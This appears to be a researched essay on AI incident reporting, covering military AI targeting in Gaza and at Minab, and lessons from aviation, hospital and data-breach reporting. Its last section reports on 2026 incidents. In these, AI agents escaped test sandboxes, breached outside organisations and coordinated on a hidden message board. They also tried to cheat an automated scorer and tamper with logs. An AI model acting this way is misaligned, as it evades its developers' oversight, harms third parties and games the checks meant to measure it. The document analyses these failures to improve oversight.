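Both public collections cover Israel's use of AI to choose targets in Gaza, so their methods can be compared directly. In April 2024, the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call published allegations about a system called Lavender, based on interviews with unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. The New York Times' *What War by A.I. Actually Looks Like* (2024) reports that the outlets had also covered AI in the war the previous November.

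The AI Incident Database lists the case as incident 672, with nine reports. According to its editors, Lavender produces a database of people linked to Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad, while a related system, the Gospel, recommends buildings to bomb. The entry's title includes the qualifiers "reportedly used" and "civilian harm allegations", and the page notes continuing disputes over the systems' accuracy and how far humans control them. The OECD's *Israel's AI-Driven Targeting in Gaza Leads to Mass Civilian Casualties* (2024) has the same date but is worded with far less doubt. According to its summary, Lavender generated "kill lists" with minimal human oversight, which led to airstrikes that killed entire families.

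The Israeli military's use of this kind of software in targeting is well established. Claims about how carefully officers reviewed its output, how often it was wrong and how many deaths resulted from its errors remain unproven. The military called some of the claims "baseless in fact" and said that others reflected a misunderstanding of its directives and international law. The Guardian published that statement as *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), and the AI Incident Database includes it among the reports on the incident. Marijan (2025) writes in *Through a Glass, Darkly*, a paper for the Canadian think tank CIGI, that Israel denies letting AI select targets without human involvement but has released little information about how the systems work.

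The record on autonomous drones is even thinner. The OECD's *AI-Powered Weapons Cause Civilian Harm Amid Global 'Oppenheimer Moment' Warning* (2024) refers to their use in Ukraine and Gaza and attributes civilian casualties to AI systems, including drones and Lavender. According to the monitor's explanation, however, the article behind the entry reports no specific incident, only officials' concern about a type of weapon. Without a particular strike, there is nothing to investigate or for an army to confirm or deny.

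### Records that militaries keep for themselves

A military could document AI incidents much better from its own files, because it knows what its software recommended and who acted on it. In November 2023 the Pentagon announced that it was building an AI Incident Repository, one of about 70 items in a new toolkit for responsible AI, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon developing repository to document when AI goes wrong*. The repository would collect "AI incidents and failures" so that staff could review them and improve later systems. It was intended for the department's own personnel, who could not yet use it. In the meantime, the toolkit linked to the public AI Incident Database, which includes civilian incidents such as self-driving cars hitting pedestrians.

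It is uncertain whether the repository was in use by 2026. In May of that year, Violet Turri of Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, which the US military funds, spoke at the NIST workshop on AI incidents. In *Exploring the AI Incident Documentation Practice*, Turri (2026) lists a mandatory repository under federal oversight among ideas for improving current practice and does not mention the Pentagon's project. The omission proves little, since an internal repository could exist without anyone discussing it at a public event. Outsiders can't tell whether such a repository is in active use or abandoned, and the announcement alone is not evidence that any military program learned from another's mistakes.

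The British Ministry of Defence published JSP 936, its directive on dependable AI in defence, in November 2024. It sets requirements for how defence organisations develop, buy and use AI, including who answers for the risks. A member of the public could use it to work out which questions the navy ought to ask about Lura, but would not find the answers there, because the directive has no collection of cases. Teams' assessments of particular systems are internal documents unless the ministry decides to release them.

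The US-led Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which 54 states had endorsed by the time of Marijan's paper, calls for methods and documentation that a state's own "relevant defense personnel" can audit. Marijan calls this internal transparency, as opposed to external transparency, which is disclosure to other states or the public.

### Why military incidents go unrecorded

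Classification is the most obvious obstacle. Logs of what a targeting system displayed, which sources it used and what an analyst did next are secret in most armed forces, and Marijan expects military AI to remain highly classified. Information can also get lost inside the organisation. In 2019 an American analyst noticed changes at the Minab site and recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database. Seven years later, the people who prepared the strike used a database that still listed the school as a military facility. A report about a software fault could be lost in the same way.

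Independent evidence of military incidents is scarce and shows only part of what happened. There was more of it for the Minab strike than for most, including commercial satellite images, missile fragments and the work of a UN-backed fact-finding mission, which found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime. This evidence could show what the building was and whose missile hit it, but not what was on a screen at Central Command. On a front line or under the sea there may be no outside evidence at all, and a drone that explodes on its target destroys any records it has not already transmitted.

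Even investigators with full access may disagree about whether AI was a cause. Officials interviewed by Bloomberg described a chain of smaller failures at Minab. The United States hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, which left less time for checks. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* reports that the Pentagon had cut the teams that work to reduce civilian harm, and that no member of those teams reviewed the site. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) focuses on the outdated intelligence and treats its use as a failure to take all feasible precautions. The OECD counts indirect contributions to harm, but an officer who entered "outdated intelligence" as the cause would have no reason to file the case in an AI repository, and the lesson about trust in Maven would be lost.

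The best argument for secrecy is that an enemy can use published information. Marijan notes that too much openness about how a system works may help an attacker interfere with it or poison its data. If Lura regularly missed one class of submarine, the Russian navy would learn from a public report which class to send. States worry about this even when they discuss only how they test their systems.

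Secrecy can also protect officials from embarrassment, and outsiders cannot easily tell that motive from a concern for security. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that some Pentagon personnel knew within hours that the United States had hit the school. In October officials told reporters that the investigation had been nearly complete for several months, and sources said that advisers to Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth wanted to hold the report until after the November elections at the earliest. The elections have no bearing on what Iran could learn from the report.

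### A shareable version of Minab

One reply to the secrecy argument is that different readers could see different versions of a record. Investigators could keep the full file, cleared officials and allies could see a detailed version, and the public could get a short account, perhaps after a delay. Marijan argues for layers of binding commitments, voluntary measures and exchanges of information, and accepts that the result would be "translucency" at best. Turri suggests a channel that removes identifying details so that engineers can report failures without fear of consequences. The Global Commission on Responsible AI in the Military Domain has proposed an international repository of military incidents, which would need some arrangement of this kind.

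Minab is a good test because press reports contain enough detail to draft the short account. A targeting database still listed a site as a military facility after its use had changed. An analyst recorded the change in a system that did not feed the database. Staff expected their targeting software to catch outdated entries, but the software's maker did not consider that its responsibility. The software reduced hours of work to minutes, and no specialist in civilian harm looked at the site.

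Such an account contains no coordinates, sources of imagery or details of how Maven works. An enemy might conclude that American checks are weak at the start of a fast campaign, which would be somewhat useful, but could not tell which other entries are out of date. Another military could use the account immediately to check whether its analysts' notes reach its target lists and whether its staff know what their software does not check.

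Some evidence suggests that the lesson is useful. After the strike, Palantir gave Maven new functions that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that these functions had already found some anomalies. This is one anonymous source, and it is unclear whether any of the anomalies would have led to a wrongful strike. Still, Palantir made a specific change to its product after a specific failure, and no comparable change has been linked to the public databases. Palantir did not need a repository to make this change because the failure involved its own customer. A shared record would matter more to militaries that buy from other suppliers.

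A serious weakness of the short account is that readers would have to trust whoever wrote it. If CNN's sources are right and officials ignored existing alerts, the lesson in the draft above is wrong, and a military that responded by adding more alerts would gain little. Only someone with access to the full file could determine whether officials ignored the alerts. A tiered system therefore needs a reviewer with security clearance, from outside the command responsible, who can compare the short account with the full file.

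Removing names would not help much either. Readers would still recognise a strike on a school on the first day of a war, and a government accused of war crimes would treat any detail in the account as a possible admission. Anonymity works better for routine faults, such as a sensor that misreads a certain kind of vehicle, because many units could have reported them.

How well a delayed-release rule works depends on when the deadline starts. The House version of the annual defence bill would require the Pentagon to give the final Minab report to the House Armed Services Committee within 30 days of completing it, according to The Straits Times. The Pentagon could avoid that deadline by leaving the investigation formally open, and in October its officials were still describing it as ongoing. A deadline counted from the date of the strike would be harder to avoid.

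The US Army's report on another attack in the same war shows what a stripped-down record can look like. On 1 March an Iranian drone killed six American soldiers at Port Shuaiba in Kuwait. The Army faced the same choice about what to release, though the case did not involve a failure of American AI. It briefed the soldiers' families and gave them a heavily redacted report of nearly 400 pages but did not publish it, as CBS News' *Army investigation defends handling of deadly Iranian drone strike after criticism* describes. The Associated Press obtained a copy in December. More than 50 pages were blank, and the readable parts offered little analysis of what the Army should do differently, according to The Straits Times' *Army made ‘every effort’ to prevent deaths from Iranian drone in Kuwait* (2026).

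The report concluded that the Army had made "every effort" to prevent casualties. In sworn statements in the same document, some soldiers contradicted that and described shortcomings in the port's security. Those statements are probably more useful than the conclusion to anyone defending a similar base. Rules for sharing military AI incidents would have to specify both what a government may black out and what it must release, including witnesses' accounts of what failed.

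## Incident reporting in aviation, hospitals and cybersecurity

Supporters of AI incident databases often point to aviation, where pilots have reported their own near misses since the 1970s and airliners now rarely crash. Many hospitals adopted incident reporting after 1999 in the hope of repeating that success, and American states began requiring companies to disclose data breaches in 2003. Hospitals have changed many procedures because of incident reports, but few studies show that this reduced harm to patients. Breach-disclosure laws may have reduced identity theft slightly. Aviation is the most persuasive example, but the effect of reporting is measured least well there because so many other things made flying safer at the same time.

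### From an event to fewer repeats

A reporting scheme reduces harm only if someone detects an event and reports it, an analyst works out the cause, and somebody with authority makes a change that causes the event to happen less often. Suppose a nurse nearly gives a patient the wrong drug because two vials have similar labels. The nurse has to notice the mistake and fill in a form, which is less likely if the hospital punishes mistakes. Whoever reads the form has to see that the labels caused the mix-up and not just carelessness. The hospital then has to buy different vials or store them apart, and the staff have to keep to the new arrangement after everyone has forgotten the incident.

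At Minab, reporting failed when the analyst's note about the school never reached the people choosing targets. In hospitals, it often fails after the report has arrived. *Handling Features of Patient Safety Incident Reporting Software* (2025) cites an earlier study in which only 3% of reported incidents came with written recommendations on how to avoid a repeat.

According to *The Safety Action Feedback and Engagement (SAFE) Loop* (2025), which describes an attempt to improve hospital reporting, near-miss reporting is also based on the assumption that many near misses usually precede a harmful event and that both have the same causes. If so, organisations can learn from near misses, which are far more common than harmful events, without anyone being hurt. If the causes differ, an organisation could eliminate most of its near misses and still have the same number of harmful events.

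### Why the number of reports misleads

The number of reports is the number of events multiplied by the share that people report. A good scheme should reduce events and increase the share reported, so a rise or fall in reports does not on its own show whether the scheme is working.

A hypothetical hospital has 100 medication errors a year, and staff report 20% of them, or 20. The hospital then fixes some of the causes, and staff come to trust the reporting scheme. The next year there are 80 errors, and staff report 40% of them, or 32. Errors have fallen by 20% but reports have risen by 60%, so anyone who compared only the number of reports would think the hospital had become more dangerous. If managers had instead punished people for reporting, errors might have risen to 120 while the share reported fell to 10%, and the drop from 20 reports to 12 would have looked like progress.

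Only an independent count of events can separate the two effects. Hospitals can get one from patients' medical records by using the Global Trigger Tool. Reviewers screen a sample of records for warning signs, then read the flagged ones closely to see whether treatment harmed the patient. Hibbert, Molloy and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing rates of adverse events detected in incident reporting*, collected 14 studies that used both this tool and the hospital's own reporting system. Reviewers read 22,589 records from 107 institutions and found 7,166 harmful events. On average, the reporting systems contained 7% of the events that reviewers found. The figure ranged from zero to 37% and was under 10% in 12 of the 14 studies.

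Record review also misses events. In one study of cancer patients, reviewers missed 19 of the 21 harmful events recorded in the reporting system. Reviewers also differ over what counts as harm, so the true share of events that staff report is uncertain, but it is clearly low. It varies so much between hospitals that Hibbert and colleagues advise against using the rate of reports to measure safety.

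They think reporting systems are better suited to finding rare, serious and new kinds of incident. The evidence in their review is mixed for serious incidents. In a Danish study, record review found ten fatal or life-threatening drug reactions, none of which was in the reporting system, but in American psychiatric wards the reporting system contained just over half of the events that caused moderate or severe harm. The claim about new kinds of incident is easier to accept, because reviewers with a list of known warning signs may overlook a problem that is not on it.

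Most AI systems have no equivalent of the medical record, so nobody knows what share of AI incidents reaches a database. The AI Incident Database's growing totals could therefore mean that AI is becoming more dangerous, that equally safe systems are being used more widely, or that fewer failures are occurring but a larger share of them is being reported.

### Aviation's neutral operator

On 1 December 1974, TWA flight 514 hit a mountain after its crew misunderstood air traffic control. According to NASA, investigators then learned that a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the same mountain. United's pilots knew about the danger, but there was no way to pass their experience on to TWA and other airlines.

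The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American accidents, recommended a system for reporting incidents, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started one in April 1975. The FAA can also punish pilots who break aviation rules, so pilots had reason not to report their own mistakes to it. The programme achieved little in its first year. In 1976 the FAA handed the collection of reports to NASA, which does aviation research but has no power to discipline pilots. The resulting Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) still operates.

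The FAA describes the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which it funds and NASA runs, as voluntary, confidential and non-punitive. Pilots, controllers, flight attendants, mechanics and ground staff can all report incidents they took part in or saw. The FAA generally waives the penalty for an inadvertent breach of the rules if the person reported it promptly, but not for deliberate breaches or crimes. This limited immunity means pilots benefit from reporting, which is unusual among reporting schemes. ASRS's own paper, *Case for Confidential Incident Reporting*, explains that the first design step was to create a system that people in aviation could trust.

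Two analysts look at each report within three working days, according to ASRS's *Program Briefing*. They combine reports about the same event into one record and choose some for closer analysis and entry in a public database. If a report reveals a hazard, they can send an alert message, with identifying details removed, to an organisation with the authority to correct it. ASRS also publishes a newsletter, *CALLBACK*, and supplies researchers with data, according to the same briefing. It therefore combines a repository, which helps researchers find patterns over years, with a form of early warning, since an alert can go out within days based on a single report.

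Had ASRS existed at the time of the United crew's near miss, analysts could have read the crew's account within days and alerted the FAA to the misunderstanding. The FAA could then have clarified the instruction, or the airlines could have warned their crews, well before the six weeks were up. Inaccurate charts and confusing runway signs are hazards of the same kind, because they would mislead the next crew as easily as the last. But ASRS can only pass on a problem, not order anyone to fix it, so the number of alert messages is not a count of hazards corrected.

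The growth of the system also does not prove that it reduced accidents. The paper *The US Aviation Safety Reporting System* reports that submissions rose from about 3,000 to 32,000 a year, most of them from pilots. The rise is good evidence that pilots trust the system, though some of it must be due to growth in flying.

Aircraft and training also improved after 1974. Airliners got alarms that warn crews when they are about to fly into the ground, the type of accident that killed the people on flight 514. Engines became more reliable, and pilots trained in better simulators. Aviation also already had a strong system for learning from crashes. The US government has been required to investigate accidents since 1926, and in 1934 Congress required public reports on the probable causes of fatal accidents and barred the use of those reports in court.

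Isolating the effect of ASRS would require a comparable group of airlines without it, and none existed because the system covered the whole country from the start. The argument for ASRS therefore has to rest on particular cases, such as the two crews and the mountain, in which it is easy to see how a report could have prevented a crash. These cases are reasonable grounds for running an inexpensive scheme, but a government cannot use them to estimate how many accidents a similar scheme for AI would prevent.

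### Changed procedures and unmeasured outcomes in hospitals

There is much more research on hospitals, since thousands of them run reporting systems and some have studied the results. Stavropoulou, Doherty and Tosey (2015), in *How effective are incident reporting systems for improving patient safety?*, reviewed 43 studies published between 1999 and early 2014, 30 of them from the United States or Britain. Eight compared reporting systems with other ways of finding errors, and 35 looked at what hospitals or health authorities had changed because of the reports and whether the changes worked.

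The eight comparisons gave no strong evidence that reporting systems perform better than the alternatives. In several, reviewing patients' records revealed more incidents than reporting did. But in one Australian intensive care unit, senior doctors encouraged reporting on their ward rounds. There, the reports identified more preventable incidents than the records did, gave more context and took less work to collect. Staff also reported faulty equipment and near misses, which they did not write in patients' notes.

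Of the other 35 studies, 33 described a correction to a procedure or technique. At Moorfields Eye Hospital in London, reports from one department led to 15 changes in practice. A Swiss unit for newborns introduced a standard prescription form and a rule that two people must check certain drugs. Neither example shows that patients became safer, and Stavropoulou and colleagues found that few studies had measured outcomes. Of the 12 studies in which hospitals trained staff in response to reports, only one offered evidence that the training had directly reduced errors. In that study, nurses were also taking over the administration of intravenous drugs from doctors, which may have contributed to the reduction.

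Some of the measured successes are convincing. In the radiotherapy department at Johns Hopkins in Baltimore, staff had sometimes delivered parts of a treatment in the wrong order. Physicists changed the display to hide the parts not in use, and the department then recorded no more treatments out of order. Another hospital began assessing each patient's risk of falling after reports showed that falls were its most common incident, and fewer falls then resulted in fractures. Fractures are a fairly good measure because they are hard to overlook, whatever staff think of the reporting system.

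Other results are harder to interpret because they come from the same reporting system that is being evaluated. A secure psychiatric hospital in Wales used its incident reports to find the times of day when violence and self-harm peaked, then changed its staffing and started therapy groups. Reported incidents fell significantly over two years. As with the invented hospital above, this could mean less violence or less reporting, although staff who are victims of violence have good reason to keep reporting it.

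Trinity Health, an American hospital group, introduced a reporting system across 36 hospitals and affiliates in 2001. The group's death rate, adjusted for how ill the patients were, later fell by 26%. Trinity was running several other safety programmes at the same time, and its staff conceded that they could not credit the fall to reporting alone.

The type of change also mattered. A Canadian hospital ran teaching sessions to stop staff from giving patients incompatible blood, but the error rate stayed the same. All four studies that described new technology reported success. There are few studies, and failures may have gone unpublished, but the pattern makes sense because a screen that hides the wrong option still works when tired staff forget their training.

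National reporting schemes worked best for medicines. Between 1969 and 2002, American regulators removed 75 drug products from the market over safety concerns and restricted 11 others. An analysis of the suspected reactions reported to them also found numerous new warnings. In Australia, reports linked the antibiotic flucloxacillin to liver damage, and doctors then prescribed it much less. A single hospital might see one such reaction in a decade and dismiss it. Pooling reports makes the pattern visible, and the regulator can then act nationwide.

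Many of the studies that Stavropoulou and colleagues reviewed only described what one department had done, without a comparison group. The reviewers chose studies for relevance and did not screen them for quality. Nine studies did not define an incident. Ten claimed changes in an organisation's culture, such as a lasting shift away from blame, but none had enough evidence to show that incident reporting had caused them.

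Later research is not much more encouraging. In *Systematic review of patient safety incident reporting practices in maternity care*, Beecham, Brady and colleagues (2025) describe under-reporting, lack of feedback and insufficient learning as persistent problems despite the spread of electronic systems. *Patient Safety Incident Reporting and Learning Systems*, a technical guide for health services, calls the benefits of reporting "still a work in progress" after nearly 20 years. The paper on the SAFE Loop cites a 2018 study of 11 Massachusetts hospitals that found preventable harm in 7% of admissions, similar to earlier findings. The hospitals did not get the dramatic improvement that aviation had led people to expect, though harm might have been even more common without reporting.

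Reporting also takes time from other work. Stavropoulou and colleagues cite an estimate that the cost of the British system was equivalent to 1,184 health service employees filling in incident forms full-time. In the six months to March 2012, the national system in England received 612,414 reports, all of which had to be read, though about 1% concerned severe harm or death. *The Rise of Patient Safety-II*, a commentary on this research, argues that health services collect too much data and do too little with it, and that staff who see no result have less reason to report again.

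### Breach-disclosure laws and identity theft

Data-breach laws allow a better test than aviation or hospitals do, because American states adopted them at different times. These laws require companies that lose personal information, such as card numbers, to tell the people affected. Lawmakers hoped customers would then protect themselves, for example by freezing their credit records, and companies would spend more on security to avoid public embarrassment.

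Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011), in *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?*, compared states before and after they adopted such a law with states that had not yet done so. They used complaints of identity theft to the Federal Trade Commission, a consumer-protection agency, from 2002 to 2009. An earlier draft sets out the method. With 50 states and 16 half-year periods, there were 800 observations, and the statistical model took roughly this form:

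log(identity thefts) = effect of law + state effect + period effect + other factors

The state effect removes lasting differences between states, such as those between California and North Dakota. The period effect removes national trends, such as a nationwide rise in fraud. The other factors include income, unemployment, population, related credit laws and reports of other kinds of fraud. The remainder is the change in identity theft that coincides with a state's new law.

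The published estimate was an average reduction of 6.1%, but earlier versions of the research gave lower figures. Schneier, in *State Data Breach Notification Laws*, reported 2% from a 2008 version with data up to 2007, and the later draft gave 5.7%, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.7% to 9.8%. If the model is right, the effect is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

Romanosky and colleagues describe the 5.7% reduction as applying to identity theft caused by data breaches, but the complaints they used do not separate thefts by cause. The figure therefore covers all reported identity theft, including theft that starts with a stolen wallet. According to the draft, company breaches caused at most 30% of thefts with a known source. If the laws affected only those thefts, they would have had to prevent about a fifth of them to reduce the total by 5.7%. That is a lot to expect from notification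 letters, since 44% of identity theft victims in one survey cited in the draft had ignored them. After a breach at the data broker ChoicePoint, fewer than 10% of the 163,000 people affected accepted free credit monitoring.

Complaints are also an imperfect count of thefts, for the same reason that hospital reports are an imperfect count of errors. A new law might make people more aware of identity theft and more likely to complain, which would hide part of the law's benefit. Romanosky and colleagues tried to correct for this by counting newspaper articles about identity theft in each state, and the result held. They did not find that stricter laws had a larger effect, and they found little evidence that the effect grew over time.

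Later research suggests that it matters who receives the notice. In *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?*, Kesari (2022) compared each state that adopted a law with a mix of other states weighted to resemble it before the change. Laws that only required companies to tell consumers had small effects. Requiring companies to notify state regulators as well reduced reports of identity theft by about 10%. Laws that did not exclude low-risk breaches increased such reports by 4%.

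The 10% effect is plausible because a regulator can investigate and compare companies, while a customer who receives a letter cannot. The 4% increase has at least two possible explanations. People who receive many notices about harmless breaches may stop reading them and miss one about a harmful breach. Or the notices may alarm people into reporting thefts they would not otherwise have reported, in which case actual theft may not have risen.

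Another peer-reviewed study, *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?*, looked at breaches instead of identity theft and found no decrease in their number or size. This is weak evidence either way on whether disclosure makes companies invest in security. Romanosky and colleagues point out that breaches enter the statistics only after a law forces companies to disclose them, so the count tends to rise even if security improves.

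Hydari, Liang and Telang (2024), in *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?*, tested the incentive more directly. In September 2014 customers learned that criminals had stolen 56 million card numbers from the American hardware chain Home Depot. Any customer backlash should have been strongest where shoppers had an alternative, so they compared 188 stores that had a branch of Lowe's, the main competitor, within three miles with 114 stores that did not. They found no evidence in 20 weeks of debit-card sales that customers had moved to Lowe's, and they conclude that the laws may be ineffective.

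That conclusion goes further than the data. The study's margins of error allow for a relative fall in sales of roughly 15%, which any retailer would notice, although the number of visits gives a tighter limit of about 5%. The study also covers only one company, for less than three months after the news. Still, if the largest retail breach of its time did not visibly drive customers away, companies may not fear disclosure as much as lawmakers assumed. An AI company that discloses a failure might also keep its customers, which would weaken the public pressure to fix the fault but also remove a reason to hide it.

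### Threat sharing and the missing AI study

In many industries, companies also exchange information about attacks through information sharing and analysis centres. These centres pass on warnings and technical details, such as the address of a server that criminals are using. A report can protect other members within minutes, because they can block the address without knowing why the first victim's defences failed.

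The evidence that information sharing works is thinner than its popularity suggests. Hydari and colleagues cite research by Zhuang and others, which found that companies improved their security after being told of their own weaknesses. That supports sending a specific warning to the party at risk, but the research did not test a sharing centre. For *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and research helped rank ways to make AI more secure. Better sharing of information and incidents came second for importance and sixth for cost-effectiveness. The ranking reflects informed opinion about what would help, and participants did not have to show that sharing had prevented an attack.

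The evidence for AI is at an even earlier stage. Paeth and colleagues wrote in 2024 that no widely shared and successful practice yet existed for reporting AI incidents. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured whether sharing reports of AI incidents prevents similar ones.

Such a study could be done with self-driving cars, because police and insurers count crashes whether or not the maker reports them. Researchers could check whether a type of crash declined more at companies that had access to a competitor's report than at companies that did not. A study of chatbots would be much harder, because nobody outside the company counts the harmful answers.

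### Conditions that make reporting work

No study has tested the features of a good reporting scheme one by one, but evidence from the three fields supports similar conclusions. People report more readily to someone who cannot punish them. That was the reason for bringing in NASA, and more than half of the 35 hospital studies mention the need for less blame or more confidentiality. In Health Quality Ontario's review of the barriers to reporting, health workers named fear of blame, fear of legal penalties, inadequate feedback and the belief that reporting does not improve safety. Confidentiality solves only the first two problems, so staff also need to hear what happened to their reports.

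A clear definition of what to report helps with collection and analysis. Hospital schemes were more likely to improve safety where the definition was precise, as with blood transfusions. If Kesari's result on low-risk breaches is a guide, the reporting threshold should also be high enough to keep trivial cases from obscuring important ones.

There is disagreement over who should run a reporting scheme. Stavropoulou and colleagues concluded that hospital reporting works best when a clinical team owns it, because doctors distrust sending forms to a central office and hearing nothing back, and because the team can make the change itself. But the successes in drug safety came from national schemes. The right choice probably depends on how common the event is and who can fix it. A ward has enough falls to learn from on its own, while cases of a rare drug reaction have to be collected nationally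 before there are enough to study.

AI resembles drugs in that thousands of organisations may use the same model, each may see a particular failure only once, and often only the company that made the model can correct it. This favours pooling reports across organisations, provided they reach someone with the power to act. It also suggests that a company's own engineers should have a reporting scheme for the faults they see every week.

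### The case for hybrid reporting

*An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024), a paper for Georgetown's CSET, argues that no single type of reporting is enough and proposes three channels. Organisations would have to report certain incidents, usually to a government agency. People and groups could voluntarily report others under clear guidelines. Members of the public, journalists and watchdogs could report whatever they noticed, as they already do to the AI Incident Database. All three channels would use a common classification, and an independent agency would investigate the most significant cases.

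Each channel would compensate for weaknesses in the others. Mandatory reports include facts that only the company knows, but they cover only incidents that meet the legal definition. Voluntary reports can cover near misses and new problems outside that definition, but Dixon and Frase found that reliance on them in American healthcare had left many incidents unreported and produced data that analysts could not compare. Public reports can reveal what a company would rather hide, but outsiders rarely know the cause. Aviation already works much like this. Investigators examine accidents with or without the airline's consent, while ASRS collects reports of smaller mistakes that could have led to an accident.

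Comparing overlapping channels can also help estimate how many incidents all of them miss. Suppose that companies report 40 incidents and the public reports 20, with 8 on both lists. The companies have caught 8 of the public's 20, or 40%. If they catch the same share of all incidents, the true total is about 100. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way. The method works only if incidents on one list are no more likely than others to be on the second. Spectacular failures tend to reach both, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low. Even a minimum estimate would improve on the present totals, which don't show how many incidents are missing.

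The most serious objection is that mandatory reporting could discourage frank voluntary reporting. Engineers, and especially company lawyers, will hesitate to disclose details of a near miss to an agency that can fine the company for it. Having separate agencies run the two channels, as the FAA and NASA do, would reduce the problem. But while the FAA could offer pilots immunity from its own penalties, an AI regulator could not by itself protect a company from lawsuits by people its product had harmed. Congress gave accident reports that kind of protection in 1934, and AI reports would probably need a similar law.

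Cost is another objection to a hybrid scheme, because three channels produce duplicates, and staff have to match and check the reports and read what is left. English hospitals had plenty of reports, and a hybrid scheme that spent its budget on collection would probably repeat their experience. Automated data collection, which Dixon and Frase suggest exploring, would make reports cheaper to produce but would not ensure that anyone acted on them. A government with limited money might do better to start with a narrow duty to report serious incidents and a well-staffed investigation team, and add the other channels once the team can keep up.

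Companies might also object that one set of rules cannot suit a medical device, a hiring tool and a coding agent. Dixon and Frase reply that a central authority could set minimum requirements and let each agency adapt them. That is sensible, but the minimum is hard to choose, and they left which incidents to report and what each report should contain to later work. The hospital and breach-law studies suggest that whether a scheme does any good depends largely on those details.

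## The AI agent intrusions of 2026 and the duty to report

In 2026, AI agents that companies were training or testing broke into other organisations' computer systems. An AI agent is an AI system that carries out many steps on its own, using tools such as a browser or a command line. The companies had not asked for the break-ins, which happened while the agents were looking for help to finish their assigned tasks.

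OpenAI's cases are the best documented, but other developers had similar ones. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests going back to April, according to Anadolu Agency. Reuters reported a fourth Anthropic case in September. Google's Gemini got into the systems of three companies during a cybersecurity test in May, according to *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії*, an article on the Ukrainian news site bzh.life. The article calls this the first known case of its kind, which can't be right if Anthropic's cases began in April.

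The table gives the main dates. A dash means that the accounts cited in this section give no date or name.

| Case | Event | Developer connected it to its agents | Developer told the victim | Publication | Who raised the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | 11–13 July | 20 July | 20 July | 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI | Hugging Face |
| Australian Medicare portal (OpenAI) | 19 June, Australian time | By 12 August | 10 September | Late September | OpenAI, after a retrospective review |
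| German wiki (OpenAI) | Earlier in 2026 | Weeks before publication | – | Early September | OpenAI employees, through Reuters |
| Three organisations (Anthropic) | From April | – | – | 30 July | Anthropic |
| Three companies (Google) | May | – | – | – | – |

### Hugging Face found the intruder first

Hugging Face is a platform where researchers share AI models and datasets. In July, OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could hack, with some of their usual safeguards switched off, in an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet. The agents got out and broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face's own staff and AI agents detected and stopped the activity, and the company published an account of the intrusion on 16 July.

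OpenAI had not yet connected the attack with its tests when it contacted Hugging Face on 17 July to ask, as a customer, whether its own data was safe. Two days later, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI's network. On 20 July, investigators following up that alert found Hugging Face passwords and keys among the files OpenAI's agents had left behind. When they called Hugging Face, its staff said they had already replaced two of these after the break-in. According to OpenAI's technical report, this exchange raised the possibility that both companies were investigating the same event. OpenAI made the incident public the next day.

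Neither company could have reconstructed the whole incident from its own records. Hugging Face could see what the intruder did but not the test that had launched it, and OpenAI could see a test going wrong but not the damage to Hugging Face. Once they shared what they had, they matched the two in less than a day. That is a fair argument for sharing information early, even when it is incomplete, though the companies only began doing so a week after the break-in ended.

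OpenAI had also missed earlier chances to stop its agents, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) points out. In May, agents in training began leaving messages for each other in a shared store of software packages, and some broke the rules by reaching the internet. An internal team noticed part of this at the time. On 27 June, an alert led OpenAI's responders to a hacking test, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July, after the software store had crashed, responders found that agents had taken control of it. They shut it down, made changes and let the tests resume on 7 July, but the agents were back on the internet a day later.

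According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know about the agents' message board, or did not see why it mattered. The company thus had its own near-miss reports, but they did not reach people who could have connected them. The 2019 note about the school in Minab similarly got lost inside the Pentagon.

OpenAI did promptly tell one outsider about a flaw in the software behind the store. It reported the flaw to JFrog, which makes the software, on 6 July, the day after shutting the store down. Engineers have long-established habits for reporting software flaws, so everyone knew whom to write to and what to include, but no such habits existed for reporting that an AI system had found the flaw by itself and used it to get around its developer's controls.

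### What METR and Redwood Research added

OpenAI asked two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to examine how the agents had behaved. Two METR employees and Redwood's chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt, spent a total of six days on OpenAI's premises, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They published a 91-page analysis on 26 August, the same day OpenAI published its 37-page report.

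The investigation found that about 1,200 agents, which should have been isolated from each other, had used the unauthorised message board. It also changed the explanation of why they attacked. In its first public statement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the models had gone to Hugging Face to steal the test's solutions. METR judged that the agents were mainly trying to understand how the automated scorer worked. According to Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the findings, the agents had within four hours devised a way to cheat on any of the tasks. They then spent days trying to make the scorer accept it, including by attempting to tamper with logs.

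The two explanations suggest different remedies. If agents break out to get the answers, a developer can store the answers somewhere safer. But if they are trying to fool the scorer, they would still have a reason to break out after the answers were moved, so a company that had read only OpenAI's first statement might have protected the wrong thing.

The investigators depended on OpenAI for access. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, although Redwood Research's version of the report lists dates in scope from 26 June. Both periods leave out the warning signs in May, which are public because OpenAI described them. OpenAI could also redact the report. The investigators state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note otherwise. This assurance is useful, but readers cannot check it.

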